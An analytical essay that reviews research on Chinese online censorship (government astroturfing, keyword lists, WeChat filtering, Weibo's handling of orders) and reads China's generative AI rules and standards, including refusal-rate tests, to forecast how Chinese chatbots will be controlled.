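King and colleagues say they could not calculate a formal standard error, and they set out their assumptions so that others could vary them. The correction for missing posts matters most, because it multiplies the estimate by about five. It depends on a type of Weibo account that carried only 689 of the 43,757 leaked posts, or 1.57 percent. If the emails had captured every post, the published method would give 88 million posts instead of 448 million. If half of the 829 additional accounts belonged to ordinary people, it would give about 268 million.

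The national estimate also depends on the choice of district. Zhanggong lies in an area where the Communist Party had one of its first bases, and more than 18,000 of the leaked posts honoured martyrs around Tomb Sweeping Day in April 2013. Without those posts, the national figure would be about 180 million at most. But King and colleagues also saw hints that the police and the Communist Youth League plant their own posts, which the estimate leaves out because the emails cover only one propaganda office.

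A figure in the low hundreds of millions is therefore reasonable, but the estimate is not precise to three digits. Even 448 million would be a small share of what people post. A little over half of those posts went on government websites, leaving 212 million among roughly 80 billion posts a year on commercial platforms, or about one in 380. (The article's figure is one in 178, apparently because it uses the full 448 million, including posts on government sites.) If the posts were spread evenly over the year, they would hardly distract anybody.

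### Why the posts change the subject

The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, in the summer of 2013, the Zhanggong office sent an email at 5:30 p.m. pointing to popular posts about the violence. By 8:00 that evening it was reporting to the city government that it had produced hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan. Another burst, of 3,500 posts, followed an explosion at the railway station in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, in 2014.

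King and colleagues conclude that the aim of flooding is to draw attention away from events that could lead to collective action. Replying to a critic prolongs the argument and annoys the critic, whereas changing the subject may end it. Leaving complaints unanswered also lets the central government keep using them to learn which local officials are doing badly. The theory fits the deletion studies, in which censors removed posts about protests far more readily than complaints about policy.

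King and colleagues discuss a more mundane explanation, that office workers whose managers reward them for the quantity of posts might write slogans because slogans are easy. Only two of the eight largest bursts in the emails followed violence. The others coincided with holidays, political meetings and official campaigns. King and colleagues reply that officials expect protests at such times, which is true, but a propaganda office would presumably write about martyrs on Martyrs' Day anyway. The Shanshan emails and the instructions telling commenters to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events" are better evidence for distraction than the overall timing of the bursts. Neither shows that distraction worked, because the study measured what the government wrote and could not measure whether readers stopped talking about the riots.

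### Scripted newspaper articles

Newspapers do some of the flooding under their own names. The Party sends editors instructions about which stories to run and how to run them. State-coordinated media is text that the state has scripted or selected and that many outlets republish.

*Censored* describes a search for coordinated coverage in the online editions of newspapers. Software compared the wording of each pair of articles and picked out near matches. Similar wording is weak evidence of coordination by itself, because newspapers everywhere reprint agency reports to save money, so the researchers checked the matches against leaked propaganda directives. Coordinated coverage was concentrated on sensitive issues and at sensitive times.

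The method works best on articles that editors copied closely. If editors are told only to play down a factory accident, each will do so in their own words, and comparing the texts will find nothing. Leaked directives are also an incomplete record of what the Party ordered. But anyone can look for copied text elsewhere. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched for it in chatbot training data.

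### Posts that few people see

A platform can also leave a post up but reduce its audience. Users call this shadow banning when the platform does not tell the writer. A researcher can detect posts that only their author can see, like those on Weibo, by looking for them from a second account. Partial reductions are much harder to measure, because a post may also reach few readers if it is dull. Trending lists and search results are similarly difficult, since an outsider does not know what they would have contained if the platform had left them alone.

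The evidence on shadow banning in China therefore comes mostly from what people say about it. *The Power and Limits of Platform Content Moderation in the Chinese Context* (Zhang, 2025) uses text analysis and interviews to examine shadow banning as a form of private power that platforms hold over users. Such work can show how users experience shadow banning, but not how many posts Weibo hides.

Researchers have had more success measuring a control that Weibo applied openly to every user. In 2021 the authorities proposed that platforms display each user's location, inferred from their internet connection. Yang and Xu (2025) studied the labels' effects on Weibo in *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*. The labels did not stop criticism from users abroad, but people in China commented less on problems in other provinces. Replies insulting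 people for where they came from surged, mostly between users in different provinces. SCCEI's brief on the study attributes the drop in comments to these replies, which made commenting on another region's affairs unpleasant without censors having to act on individual posts.

Yang and Xu also point to a weakness in the data that most Weibo studies use. Public collections often save posts only after censors have screened them, overrepresent accounts with many followers, and leave out the comment threads beneath posts. Many government commenters work in those threads, so a researcher relying on such a collection would miss the deletions and much of the flooding.

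### When people notice

The blocking of Instagram gives some idea of how people resist censorship that they notice. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked the service on the mainland. Roberts and William Hobbs found that, in a sample of posts tagged with a location, the number of people using Instagram each day from the mainland fell to a little over half its previous level. But people also downloaded what the two believe were millions of VPNs. One VPN rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth.

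Once people had a VPN, they could also visit the other sites the firewall blocked. Many new mainland users joined Twitter, where at first they mostly followed entertainers and athletes. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose, including views of pages about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Interest in the Hong Kong protests probably does not explain the change, because Twitter use did not jump during the first days of the protests or in Hong Kong.

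These Instagram users wanted their photographs back and to resume a habit, not to defy anybody. Google's users, by contrast, drifted away to Chinese services during about four years of throttling before a complete block in 2014. The cases also differ because Gmail had good Chinese substitutes, while Instagram had no close one. Still, with gradual throttling, there was no particular day that would prompt people to look for a VPN.

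Other evidence concerns people who know they have run into censorship. *Censored* compared pairs of Weibo users who had written similar posts, only one of which the censors removed. The users who lost a post were more likely to keep writing about the subject and to complain about censorship. In an experiment, people who saw a page saying an article was blocked were more likely to keep reading about its topic, and afterwards they expressed less support for internet regulation. During Chen and Yang's study, the firewall blocked *The Economist* in April 2016 after it had criticised China's leaders, and a group of students who noticed the block spent significantly more time reading the magazine.

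Hidden removal seems to work differently. *The Rise of Sina Weibo and Soft Censorship* cites research on blog posts about Tibetans who set fire to themselves in protest. When censors erased such posts without a trace, other people became less likely to write about the subject. This is not quite the opposite of the block-page result because, as the article notes, writing about Tibet is riskier than reading about it. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of noticing the censorship.

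People who notice censorship do not always get angry, either. Wang and Mark surveyed Chinese internet users in *Internet Censorship in China* and found that censorship comes to seem normal to them over time. Wenqing Cheng surveyed about 780 Weibo users, and Bruns (2026) summarised the results in *User Experiences of Censorship in China*. Users who had received direct notices of censorship trusted the platform's algorithms more, and those with more trust were more supportive of censorship. Users who had discovered shadow bans trusted the algorithms less. Cheng surveyed users only once, so the results cannot establish what caused what, and some respondents may have censored their answers.

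On balance, the evidence suggests that control people do not notice provokes less resistance than control that suddenly takes away something they use or want to read. However, people can get used to open, routine restrictions, and a hidden restriction can backfire when they find it. A chatbot's refusal is hard to miss, but users who do not already know the facts have no way to notice that a fluent answer leaves out the sensitive part. A company that is free to choose therefore has some reason to prefer such an answer to a refusal.

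## Measuring how companies differ in carrying out orders

Chinese companies block noticeably different things, even though they answer to the same state. Researchers have compared them by testing several services side by side and by extracting the lists of banned words that some companies stored in their software. Leaked records from Weibo also show what its managers did with the orders they received.

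### Fifteen blog hosts

OpenNet Initiative's *Studying Chinese blog censorship* describes a blogger named Liu who wrote on about a dozen blog-hosting sites because they all seemed to censor by different criteria. Liu's conversation with the researcher Rebecca MacKinnon led to a systematic comparison of the hosts. MacKinnon's *China's Censorship 2.0* (2009) found that censorship varied widely from company to company and that a good deal of politically sensitive material survived. OpenNet Initiative's *How China censors blogs* (2009) reports that the 15 hosts differed even more than expected.

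A test like this can find censorship only of material the researchers think of posting. Having a company's complete list of banned words would avoid this problem, and a few companies made the mistake of sending theirs to every user.

### Two chat programs, two lists

TOM-Skype was a Chinese version of Skype, and Sina UC was a chat program from Weibo's parent company, Sina. Both checked messages on the user's own computer, so each downloaded an encrypted list of keywords. Knockel, Crandall and Saia, in *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures*, decrypted TOM-Skype's lists, and a larger team then followed both programs until January 2013. To break the encryption in some versions, the team made TOM-Skype fetch its list from their own server. They knew the list included a certain English swear word, so they deleted half the lines at a time until they found the one that blocked it, then altered that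 line until they worked out how it was encrypted.

A common measure of overlap between two lists is the Jaccard coefficient:

overlap = words on both lists ÷ words on at least one list

Suppose one company bans "June Fourth", "Falun Gong", "casino" and "Ai Weiwei", and another bans "May 35th", "Falun Gong" and "poker". They share one of six distinct terms, an overlap of about 0.17. But "May 35th" is a code for 4 June, and "casino" and "poker" both concern gambling, so the companies share three of four topics, an overlap of 0.75.

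*Chat program censorship and surveillance in China* found 4,256 different keywords on the lists used by TOM-Skype and Sina UC, of which 138 (3.2%) appeared on both. The difference in length between the lists does not explain the small overlap. The article's percentages imply about 1,800 keywords for Sina UC and 2,600 for TOM-Skype, so the overlap could have reached about 70% if the longer list had contained all of the shorter one.

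Some of the mismatch comes from the lists' different purposes. TOM-Skype used several of its lists only to report messages to the company, without blocking them. Sina UC used one of its lists to restrict usernames, and it included words like "system", probably to stop people posing as staff. It is fairer to compare the keywords on a subject that both companies clearly wanted to control. Sina UC had 190 keywords about the 1989 Tiananmen killings and TOM-Skype had 95, but they shared only 13 of the 272 distinct keywords, an overlap of 0.048. Crandall and colleagues concluded that the authorities had probably given the companies general guidance but no common list.

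News events produced larger differences, because sometimes only one company reacted. TOM-Skype's lists referred to all 21 events that the researchers identified, and Sina UC's to eight. TOM-Skype's speed also varied. It took no more than three days to add keywords about a fatal Ferrari crash involving a senior official's son, but eight months to add any about a train collision that killed 40 people. Yet leaked instructions show that the authorities tried within days to limit coverage of the collision.

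In one case the researchers could compare both companies' responses with a leaked order. On 15 September 2012, during violent protests over islands claimed by China and Japan, the government's information office told all websites to remove material encouraging anti-Japanese demonstrations. Two days later Sina UC removed ten keywords on the subject from its list. It emptied most of its lists the same day, and may have moved its checks to its own servers, where outsiders could not see them. On 20 September TOM-Skype added 11 keywords on the subject to a surveillance list, but encrypted them with an outdated method, so they had no effect.

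Both programs were minor. TOM-Skype had about 2 million daily users, against 190 million for the market leader, QQ. A small company may block less because it has fewer staff, not because it understands its orders differently. Aase, Crandall and colleagues similarly argue that anyone comparing two censors has to consider their motivation, resources and time.

### Who decides what a game blocks

Two programs are too few to show why lists differ. Mobile games provided many more lists to compare, because they commonly filter player names and chat. Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata (2017), in *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games*, searched the files of 836 games for words such as "falun" and for labels such as "blacklist". They recovered 132 lists from 113 games, containing 152,114 different keywords in total.

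They measured overlap with cosine similarity, which is less sensitive to differences in length. If every word appears once on a list, the formula is:

cosine similarity = words on both lists ÷ √(length of first list × length of second list)

In the example above, this gives 1/√(4 × 3), or about 0.29.

If city governments set the rules, games from the same city should have similar lists. If regulators had different rules for each type of game, games of the same genre should have similar lists. If lists reflected whatever was sensitive when a game won approval, games approved around the same time should have similar lists. If companies decided what to include themselves, games from the same developer or publisher should have similar lists.

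The researchers checked each possibility with a Mantel test, which calculates the correlation between how similar two lists are and some feature of the pair, such as having the same developer. The test then shuffles the games many times to see how often chance produces a correlation as strong. An ordinary significance test would be misleading because it assumes the pairs are independent, and each of the 132 lists appears in 131 of the 8,646 pairs.

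| What a pair of games has in common | Correlation, first sample | Correlation, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| City of publisher | −0.014 | – |
| City of developer | −0.007 | – |
| Genre | −0.013 | – |
| Similar approval date | 0.16 | −0.056 |
| Publisher | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Developer | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Half the games in the first sample shared a publisher with no other game, so Knockel and colleagues drew a second sample from well-known publishers and developers. In the second sample, the effect of approval date disappeared and the effects of publisher and developer grew slightly. They concluded that the state delegates the choice of which words to censor to the lowest level it can.

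The evidence against city and genre rules is good, but the evidence for company choice is weaker. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in similarity. A developer might also reuse an old file in its next game without anyone deciding what it should contain. Some entries, including the names of rival games, were plainly commercial.

Perhaps the most telling fact is that game companies had to submit their keyword lists to regulators, according to Citizen Lab's summary of the study, *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017). The state could therefore have made the lists uniform, but either it did not want to or nobody there compared them.

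### Keyword combinations on WeChat

WeChat checks messages on its own servers, so nobody can extract its censorship list from the app. Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2020), in *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies*, reconstructed part of the list by sending news articles through a group chat. The group had two accounts registered to Canadian phone numbers and one to a mainland Chinese number. The researchers sent each article from one Canadian account and checked whether it reached the Chinese account.

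The tests required a Chinese account because WeChat censored keywords in chats only for users who had registered with a mainland number, as Ruan and co-authors had reported in 2016. These users remained censored even if they later switched to a foreign number. A tester who signs up abroad could therefore see an uncensored service and wrongly conclude that the company does not censor. WeChat also did not notify senders when it blocked their messages.

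When an article failed to arrive, the researchers deleted half of it and sent it again. If the remaining half still failed to arrive, the deleted half wasn't needed to trigger the censorship. They repeated this until only the essential characters were left, then inserted other text between them to find where one keyword ended and the next began. Most of the triggers they found were combinations of keywords. A message containing "Xi Jinping", "strongman politics" and "19th Party Congress" disappeared, though each phrase got through alone.

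The researchers ran these tests around the Communist Party's congress of October 2017, where Xi extended his power. They found 531 blocked combinations related to it. The number of new combinations peaked four days before the congress opened, and by the following September WeChat had unblocked 402 of the 531, or 75.7 percent. Blocks on combinations about Xi generally lasted longest.

To estimate how much each combination blocked, Ruan and colleagues multiplied the frequencies of its phrases in their articles by the number of days the combination stayed on the list. If two phrases had frequencies of 1 and 2 percent and the block lasted 50 days, the score would be 0.01 × 0.02 × 50, or 0.01. This treats the phrases as unrelated, although some, such as "Xi Jinping" and "Party Congress", tend to appear together. Of the 531 combinations, 66 accounted for about 95 percent of the total score.

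This suggests a weakness in the overlap studies, which give a rare code word the same weight as a common name. Two companies could share only a few broad terms and still block many of the same messages. The low overlap is good evidence that companies did not copy a central list, but it probably exaggerates how different the services felt to users.

WeChat also blocked neutral references to Party policy and ideology. The researchers found 42 such combinations before the congress, all taken from articles by Xinhua, the state news agency that the authorities had told other media to use as their reference for covering the event. One consisted of "Belt and Road Initiative", "Silk Road Economic Belt", "construct" and "vision". Very little except official prose would contain all four, so it is hard to see why a censor would block that combination.

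The treatment of delegates also suggests that companies had discretion. WeChat blocked the names of only 23 of the 2,287 delegates, nearly all for about two days, and may have done so by mistake. At the previous congress in 2012, Weibo had blocked searches for 207 delegates. The five years between the congresses could explain some of that difference, and so could the fact that WeChat was blocking chat messages while Weibo was blocking searches.

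### What Weibo did with its orders

Keyword lists show what a company blocked but not what the state had asked for. Some evidence of those requests comes from several hundred pages of internal logs that a former employee of Weibo's censorship department gave to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group. CPJ's *The business of censorship* (2016) describes the logs as covering most of the department's shift orders from April 2011 to late 2014. Sina, Weibo's parent company, would not confirm that the logs were genuine.

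A government relations specialist at Sina received orders from officials over chat apps and passed them to the department's managers. Most of these orders were clear and urgent, naming accounts or posts to remove. The specialist also went to government meetings and brought back what a former employee called "very vague orders". Many agencies, even the Ministry of Agriculture, could make demands. The department had only about 150 people, which supports Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that software did much of the reviewing.

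Managers had some freedom over how severe to be. In January 2013, journalists at the newspaper Southern Weekly protested that officials had rewritten their new year editorial. Weibo's managers told staff to remove attacks on the provincial propaganda chief but leave ordinary negative posts alone. A few days later they asked staff mainly to stop people sharing posts, to hide only extreme ones, and not to "overkill". In the entry for 4 January, managers told staff not to be stricter than Tencent, which then ran a rival microblog.

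*The limits of commercialized censorship in China* (Miller, 2018) used leaked Weibo documents and found that the company disobeyed 16 percent of the government's directives, mainly because it was concerned about censoring more strictly than Tencent. Users who could not discuss a scandal on Weibo could go to a competitor, so each company had a reason not to censor first. Miller also found that the division of authority among many state agencies made disobedience worse. The figure describes one company while it had a close rival, and a company without one might obey more.

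King and colleagues' 2013 study found that censors single out collective action, but it excluded Weibo-style messages. According to Ruan and colleagues, a later study by Miller found that Weibo censored posts about collective action, political humour and criticism of the government at similar rates. Both results could be correct for the platforms they cover, so a forecast should not assume that every company singles out collective action.

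### Weak control or deliberate vagueness

These differences may arise because the state has weak control over companies. In *Principal-Agent Dilemma in China’s Social Media Sector?*, Lagerkvist (2012) studies the rule that users must register under their real names and argues that companies comply only conditionally. Sina told investors in its 2011 annual report that it had been unable to verify everyone who posted on Weibo, partly because of users' habits and unclear procedures. Miller's 16 percent fits this explanation well.

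Batke and Edelson instead argue that vague rules suit the state because they make companies over-censor. The sinologist Perry Link compared the system to an anaconda in a chandelier, which rarely moves but makes everyone below careful. Companies have reason to be careful, since the microblog Fanfou was offline for 16 months after its users posted about riots in Urumqi in 2009. WeChat's blocking of Party slogans suggests that the company feared punishment for blocking too little but not for blocking too much. However, Ruan and colleagues could not tell whether WeChat or the state had made that decision. Officials may have preferred no discussion of the congress to one they could not steer.

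The state can give specific orders. *China's Media Censorship* (Tai, 2014) analysed 1,403 secret directives from the propaganda authorities. But these directives were about news coverage, and the state may still be unable to write a complete list of what platforms should censor.

The Weibo logs could help separate the two explanations, because they contain both clear and vague orders. If control is weak, Weibo should have disobeyed clear orders fairly often when they threatened its business. If vagueness makes companies cautious, Weibo should have obeyed the clear orders and censored more than necessary under the vague ones. The instruction not to overkill counts against the idea that companies always err towards more censorship, though it comes from a single event.

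Another test is whether the state punishes companies for missing banned content but rarely for removing harmless content, as it should if it uses vagueness as a tool. Sixteen neutral references to Party policy were still blocked on WeChat almost a year after the congress, so any objection the government may have made had little effect. Researchers could also study what happens when a regulator replaces a vague rule with a precise one. If uncertainty was causing companies to block harmless material, they should then block less of it. None of these tests would show why officials wrote the rules as they did. Researchers would need the officials' drafts or correspondence for that.

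On current evidence, companies obey most direct orders, evade some that would drive users away, and block too much when an event is important and the limits are unclear. Vague rules plausibly cause this excess blocking, but it is still a guess that officials intend it.

Companies may also come to censor more alike even if the state's orders don't change. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent Silencing Industry* (2025) describes a market in which staffing firms and state-owned media agencies sell censorship as a service. *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) studies an automated censorship system that its developer sells commercially. If two chatbots block the same unusual phrases, their makers may have bought the same filter.

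## Reading what the rules require of chatbots

Researchers who studied the platforms had to use leaks and the posts that disappeared to infer what the state wanted. For chatbots, the state has published many of its demands, some of them numerical. Some clauses specify how companies must control a chatbot, while others specify only the required result.

### The Interim Measures

The basic legal text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires companies to uphold "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites subversion, undermines national unity, harms the nation's image or promotes terrorism, as well as obscenity and "fake and harmful information". It names no event or person, and does not specify how companies should keep out the banned content.

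Article 9 holds the company responsible as the producer of its chatbot's answers. Under delegated enforcement, a platform shares the blame for posts with the users who write them, but a chatbot company has nobody to share it with, except perhaps a user who tricked the model.

Article 14 comes closer to prescribing a method. A company that discovers illegal content must take steps such as stopping the output and removing it, correct the model by means such as further training, and report to the authorities. The article thus covers both stopping the output, which takes minutes, and further training, which takes weeks.

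Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice seems to include any popular chatbot. The company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe this filing as government approval that a company needs before release. They report that 238 services completed it in 2024. Digital Policy Alert counted another 48 in January and February 2026 (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) and 72 more in the following notice, for March and April.

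Article 21 relies mainly on older statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law, for penalties. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to make corrections or the case is serious.

Article 2 limits these rules to services offered to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that develops a model without offering it to that public is exempt, so a company that only posted open weights on a foreign website would apparently fall outside the rules. But most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China. Unless they train a separate version for foreigners, the weights they publish will reflect whatever training the domestic service needed.

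### Later rules

Most of the rules added since 2023 have little to do with how chatbots answer political questions. According to Xinhua, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry visible or embedded labels since September 2025. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that a general AI law was still being drafted in July 2026, when the national planning agency called for faster progress.

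Rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person for sustained emotional interaction, so they don't apply to ordinary question-answering chatbots. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that the companies behind both chatbots decided to switch off, by the day the rules began, the custom agents that users could set up with their own personalities. Doubao's company cited only "product adjustments", but the timing suggests that both companies found it easier to withdraw the feature than to make it comply.

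### The technical standards

The numbers come from two documents. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, is from the national standards committee TC260 and explains how a company should assess itself before filing. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, is a national standard based on TC260-003. It is numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and took effect in November 2025.

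The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies may in principle ignore. But its introduction states that it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that wants permission to operate has good reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, and presumably thought they could meet its targets.

Some figures in the 2025 standard are in its main text, and others are in an appendix marked "for reference". The table lists the clauses that matter most for political content.

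| Requirement | Where it appears | Point of control | Method or result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce no prohibited content | Interim Measures, article 4 | Everything the user sees | Result |
| Stop illegal output, correct the model and report | Interim Measures, article 14 | Output filter and further training | Method |
| Reject any source with over 5% illegal or unhealthy content | 2025 standard, main text | Data for first training | Method |
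| Filter all training data | 2025 standard, main text | Data for both rounds of training | Method, but the company picks the filter |
| Keep at least 90% of the model's raw answers free of listed risks | 2025 standard, main text | The trained model | Result |
| Check users' questions with keywords, filter models or other means | 2025 standard, main text | Input filter | Method |
| Check the answers of a model that runs on a phone or other device | 2025 standard, main text | Output filter on the device | Method |
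| Refuse at least 95% of one set of questions and at most 5% of another | 2025 standard, appendix | The trained model, and perhaps the input filter | Result |
| Keep at least 10,000 keywords and update them weekly | 2025 standard, appendix | Filters and checks on training data | Method |

The clause on users' questions requires a company to detect illegal input and suspend users who keep sending it, but does not explicitly require the company to block each question. The 2024 document set the limit at three illegal inputs in a row or five in a day. Under the 2025 standard, each company sets and announces its own limit.

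A model running outside the company's servers generally has no filters, but the clause on devices requires an official phone version to include a security module that checks answers. The module has a keyword list that the company updates whenever the phone is online. Seven such phone services completed their filing in July 2026, according to 植德律师事务所.

The standard has no clause on retrieval. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), explains that rules from 2022 on recommendation algorithms do cover search ranking and filtering. The main duties it lists concern filing, unfair pricing, user choice and protection of minors and the elderly, and none of them specifies which websites a chatbot company should search. The company is still liable for an answer that repeats something illegal from a web page, so it has a reason to restrict the search even without an order.

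### Limits on training sources

A company must sample each source before collecting it and again afterwards, and reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy. If 40 of a news site's 1,000 articles contain such material, the company may use the site after filtering them out. With 60 such articles, it must leave out the whole site, including the other 940.

The list of risks includes harming the national image, so a foreign newspaper that often criticises the Chinese government could fail this test. The model would then lose the newspaper's sports reports too. However, the standard counts a domain name, a data supplier or an entire open-source dataset as a source, so a company could reject a newspaper's website but collect the same articles as a small part of a huge public dataset that passes.

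The company then filters everything it collects. The appendix requires at least 96 percent of 4,000 items checked by hand to be clean, and at least 98 percent of a larger sample checked by software. Under the standard, companies should also combine foreign and domestic data "reasonably", but it gives no ratio.

The 2024 document went further and banned training on any information that the state blocks. Read literally, the ban would exclude Chinese-language Wikipedia. The 2025 standard does not repeat the ban or state that it replaces the 2024 document, so it is unclear whether the ban still applies.

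### A list that companies write themselves

The state sets precise minimum sizes for the keyword library but is vague about its content. The library must have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of eight risks under the heading of socialist core values and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These category minimums add up to 2,500 entries (8 × 200 + 9 × 100). The company decides what the other 7,500 cover and chooses the words for all 10,000.

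Companies that wrote their own lists for chat programs and games ended up with very different ones. This could happen again because the standard sets no common list, although a minimum size should rule out very short ones. The 2025 standard gives the library's size only as a reference figure, but a draft companion standard on training data, in CSET's translation, has its keyword requirements in an appendix marked "normative", meaning that a company has to meet them to comply.

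Companies write their own test questions too. They must keep a main bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out all 31 listed risks, and update it monthly. To check the 90 percent requirement, a tester asks the model at least 1,000 of these questions and counts the acceptable answers.

Both documents define model-generated content as the text a model produces before any further processing. Read literally, this means a company cannot use an output filter to reach 90 percent and has to train the model. A model that just passes may still give 100 bad answers in a test of 1,000 questions. The questions are deliberately provocative, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower, but the company is liable for every bad answer that reaches the public. It therefore has a strong reason to add a filter even after the model passes.

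### Questions a chatbot must answer

The standard requires a chatbot to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. To test this, the company writes two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the chatbot should refuse and one of questions it should answer. A tester draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The chatbot should refuse at least 95 percent of those from the first bank and no more than 5 percent of those from the second.

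The questions a chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. A company that blocked every question containing "Communist Party" would probably exceed the ceiling on refusals.

The ceiling on refusals makes official answers attractive to companies. When a user asks about China's political system, the chatbot has to reply, and its reply must not harm the national image. Giving the state's position meets both conditions. Neither document requires companies to train chatbots to give official answers, but the 2024 text comes close, since it does require them to check users' input so as to guide the model towards "positive" content.

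The ceiling on needless refusals is weak evidence against the theory that officials keep rules vague because they want companies to censor too much. It would be odd for officials who wanted that to write down such a limit. But the limit is in a reference appendix, and a company can fill its question bank with harmless history questions, such as when the Ming dynasty began, and leave out questions about 1989.

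### Why a company would add a filter

The 95 percent rule has a consequence that is easy to miss. In a test of 300 questions, 95 percent is 285, so the chatbot may fail to refuse at most 15. Even a chatbot whose true refusal rate is below 95 percent will sometimes pass by luck. If p is the true rate and each question is an independent trial, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = sum, for k = 0 to 15, of C(300, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(300 − k)

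Here k is the number of questions the chatbot wrongly answers, and C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from the 300.

A chatbot with a true rate of 93 percent wrongly answers 7 percent of the 300 questions, or 21 on average. The standard deviation is √(300 × 0.07 × 0.93), or about 4.4, so 15 wrong answers would be well below its average. At 98 percent, the average is only six wrong answers, and 16 would be very unlikely.

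| True refusal rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 93% | 10% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 96% | 85% |
| 97% | 98% |
| 98% | 99.96% |

A chatbot that exactly meets the standard fails more than 40 percent of the time. To be confident of passing, a company has to aim for 97 or 98 percent.

Suppose its model refuses only 93 percent of the questions it should. More training might close the gap, but slowly, and perhaps with more needless refusals. A filter works faster. If it catches a share c of the questions that the model wrongly answers, the combined failure rate is 0.07 × (1 − c). A filter that catches half of them lowers the failure rate to 3.5 percent and raises the chance of passing from 10 to about 93 percent. One that catches five-sevenths lowers the failure rate to 2 percent, and the chatbot almost always passes.

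A simple filter is enough, because the company wrote the question bank and knows which questions the model gets wrong. The company could add phrases from those questions to its keyword list.

The ceiling on needless refusals limits how crude the filter can be. If the model refuses 2 percent of the questions it ought to answer and the filter blocks 4 percent of the rest, the chatbot refuses 5.9 percent in total (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.04). Adding the filter lowers the chatbot's chance of staying within the ceiling from almost certain to about 30 percent. The two limits together favour a filter aimed narrowly at the model's known failures, or one that classifies questions by meaning instead of matching words.

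The calculation treats the question bank as unlimited. If the bank has exactly 500 questions, a model at 93 percent gets 35 wrong, and its chance of passing falls to about 3 percent. A model at 98 percent gets ten wrong and cannot fail. However, a company that assesses itself could keep drawing new samples until it passes. With a 10 percent chance each time, five attempts would give it about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once.

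A more serious objection is that blocks by a separate filter might not count as refusals. The appendix refers to "the model's" refusal rate and doesn't mention filters. In the 2024 document, the duty to refuse extreme questions appears under services to users, right after the duty to check their input, which suggests a test of the whole service. The 2025 standard moves it to a section on the model's output. If testers now switch off the filters, a company can reach 95 percent only by training the model to refuse, but if they use the chatbot as the public does, refusals by either the model or a filter will probably count.

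### Inspections and campaigns

Under the 2024 document, a company can assess itself or hire an outside agency. If it assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for legal compliance must sign the report. A company that falls short on some clauses can still submit the report, with an explanation and a plan to fix the problem.

Regulators also run their own tests. Pan and Xu quote the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, as saying that specialised CAC teams audit models with a strong focus on "high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. An "appropriate" response could be a refusal or an official answer. The quotation does not include the inspectors' pass mark, which may be stricter than the published one.

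After release, the main pressure comes from campaigns. The CAC ran one against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025. CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster, reported that by June the CAC had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items and closed over 3,700 accounts. Most of this had little to do with what chatbots say about politics. The targets included tools that digitally undress people, unauthorised copies of faces and voices, and unregistered AI services, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025).

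But the campaign did change some companies' political controls. According to a CAC report that Pan and Xu quote, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages. Qihoo 360 and DeepInsight improved the software that judges the meaning of text, so that it would block politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately. Baichuan's change affects the data used to first train its model, while the other two companies' changes appear to affect filters around the model.

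The 2026 campaign again covered both. Its targets included data poisoning, which means deliberately planting harmful training material, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026).

The CAC's accounts of the two campaigns describe companies blocking more, blocking more accurately or screening their data more strictly. They mention no company that had to make its chatbot refuse less. More accurate blocking might reduce needless refusals as a side effect, but there is no sign yet that regulators enforce the 5 percent ceiling as seriously as the bans.

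## Turning the record into a forecast for chatbots

The rules determine part of how a Chinese company will control its chatbot. The platform studies may help predict the rest, such as how much companies will differ and how often users will notice. A forecast should draw only on the rules and those studies, because a chatbot test result that helped shape a prediction can't also confirm it. But anyone writing in late 2026 already knows some of the results, and hindsight may affect which predictions seem worth making. Stating what would refute each prediction limits the effect of hindsight.

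### From liability to methods

The argument starts from the Interim Measures' explicit rule that a company is liable for whatever its chatbot writes. Game companies faced similar pressure. According to Citizen Lab, they risked fines or the loss of their business licences if they broke the content rules.

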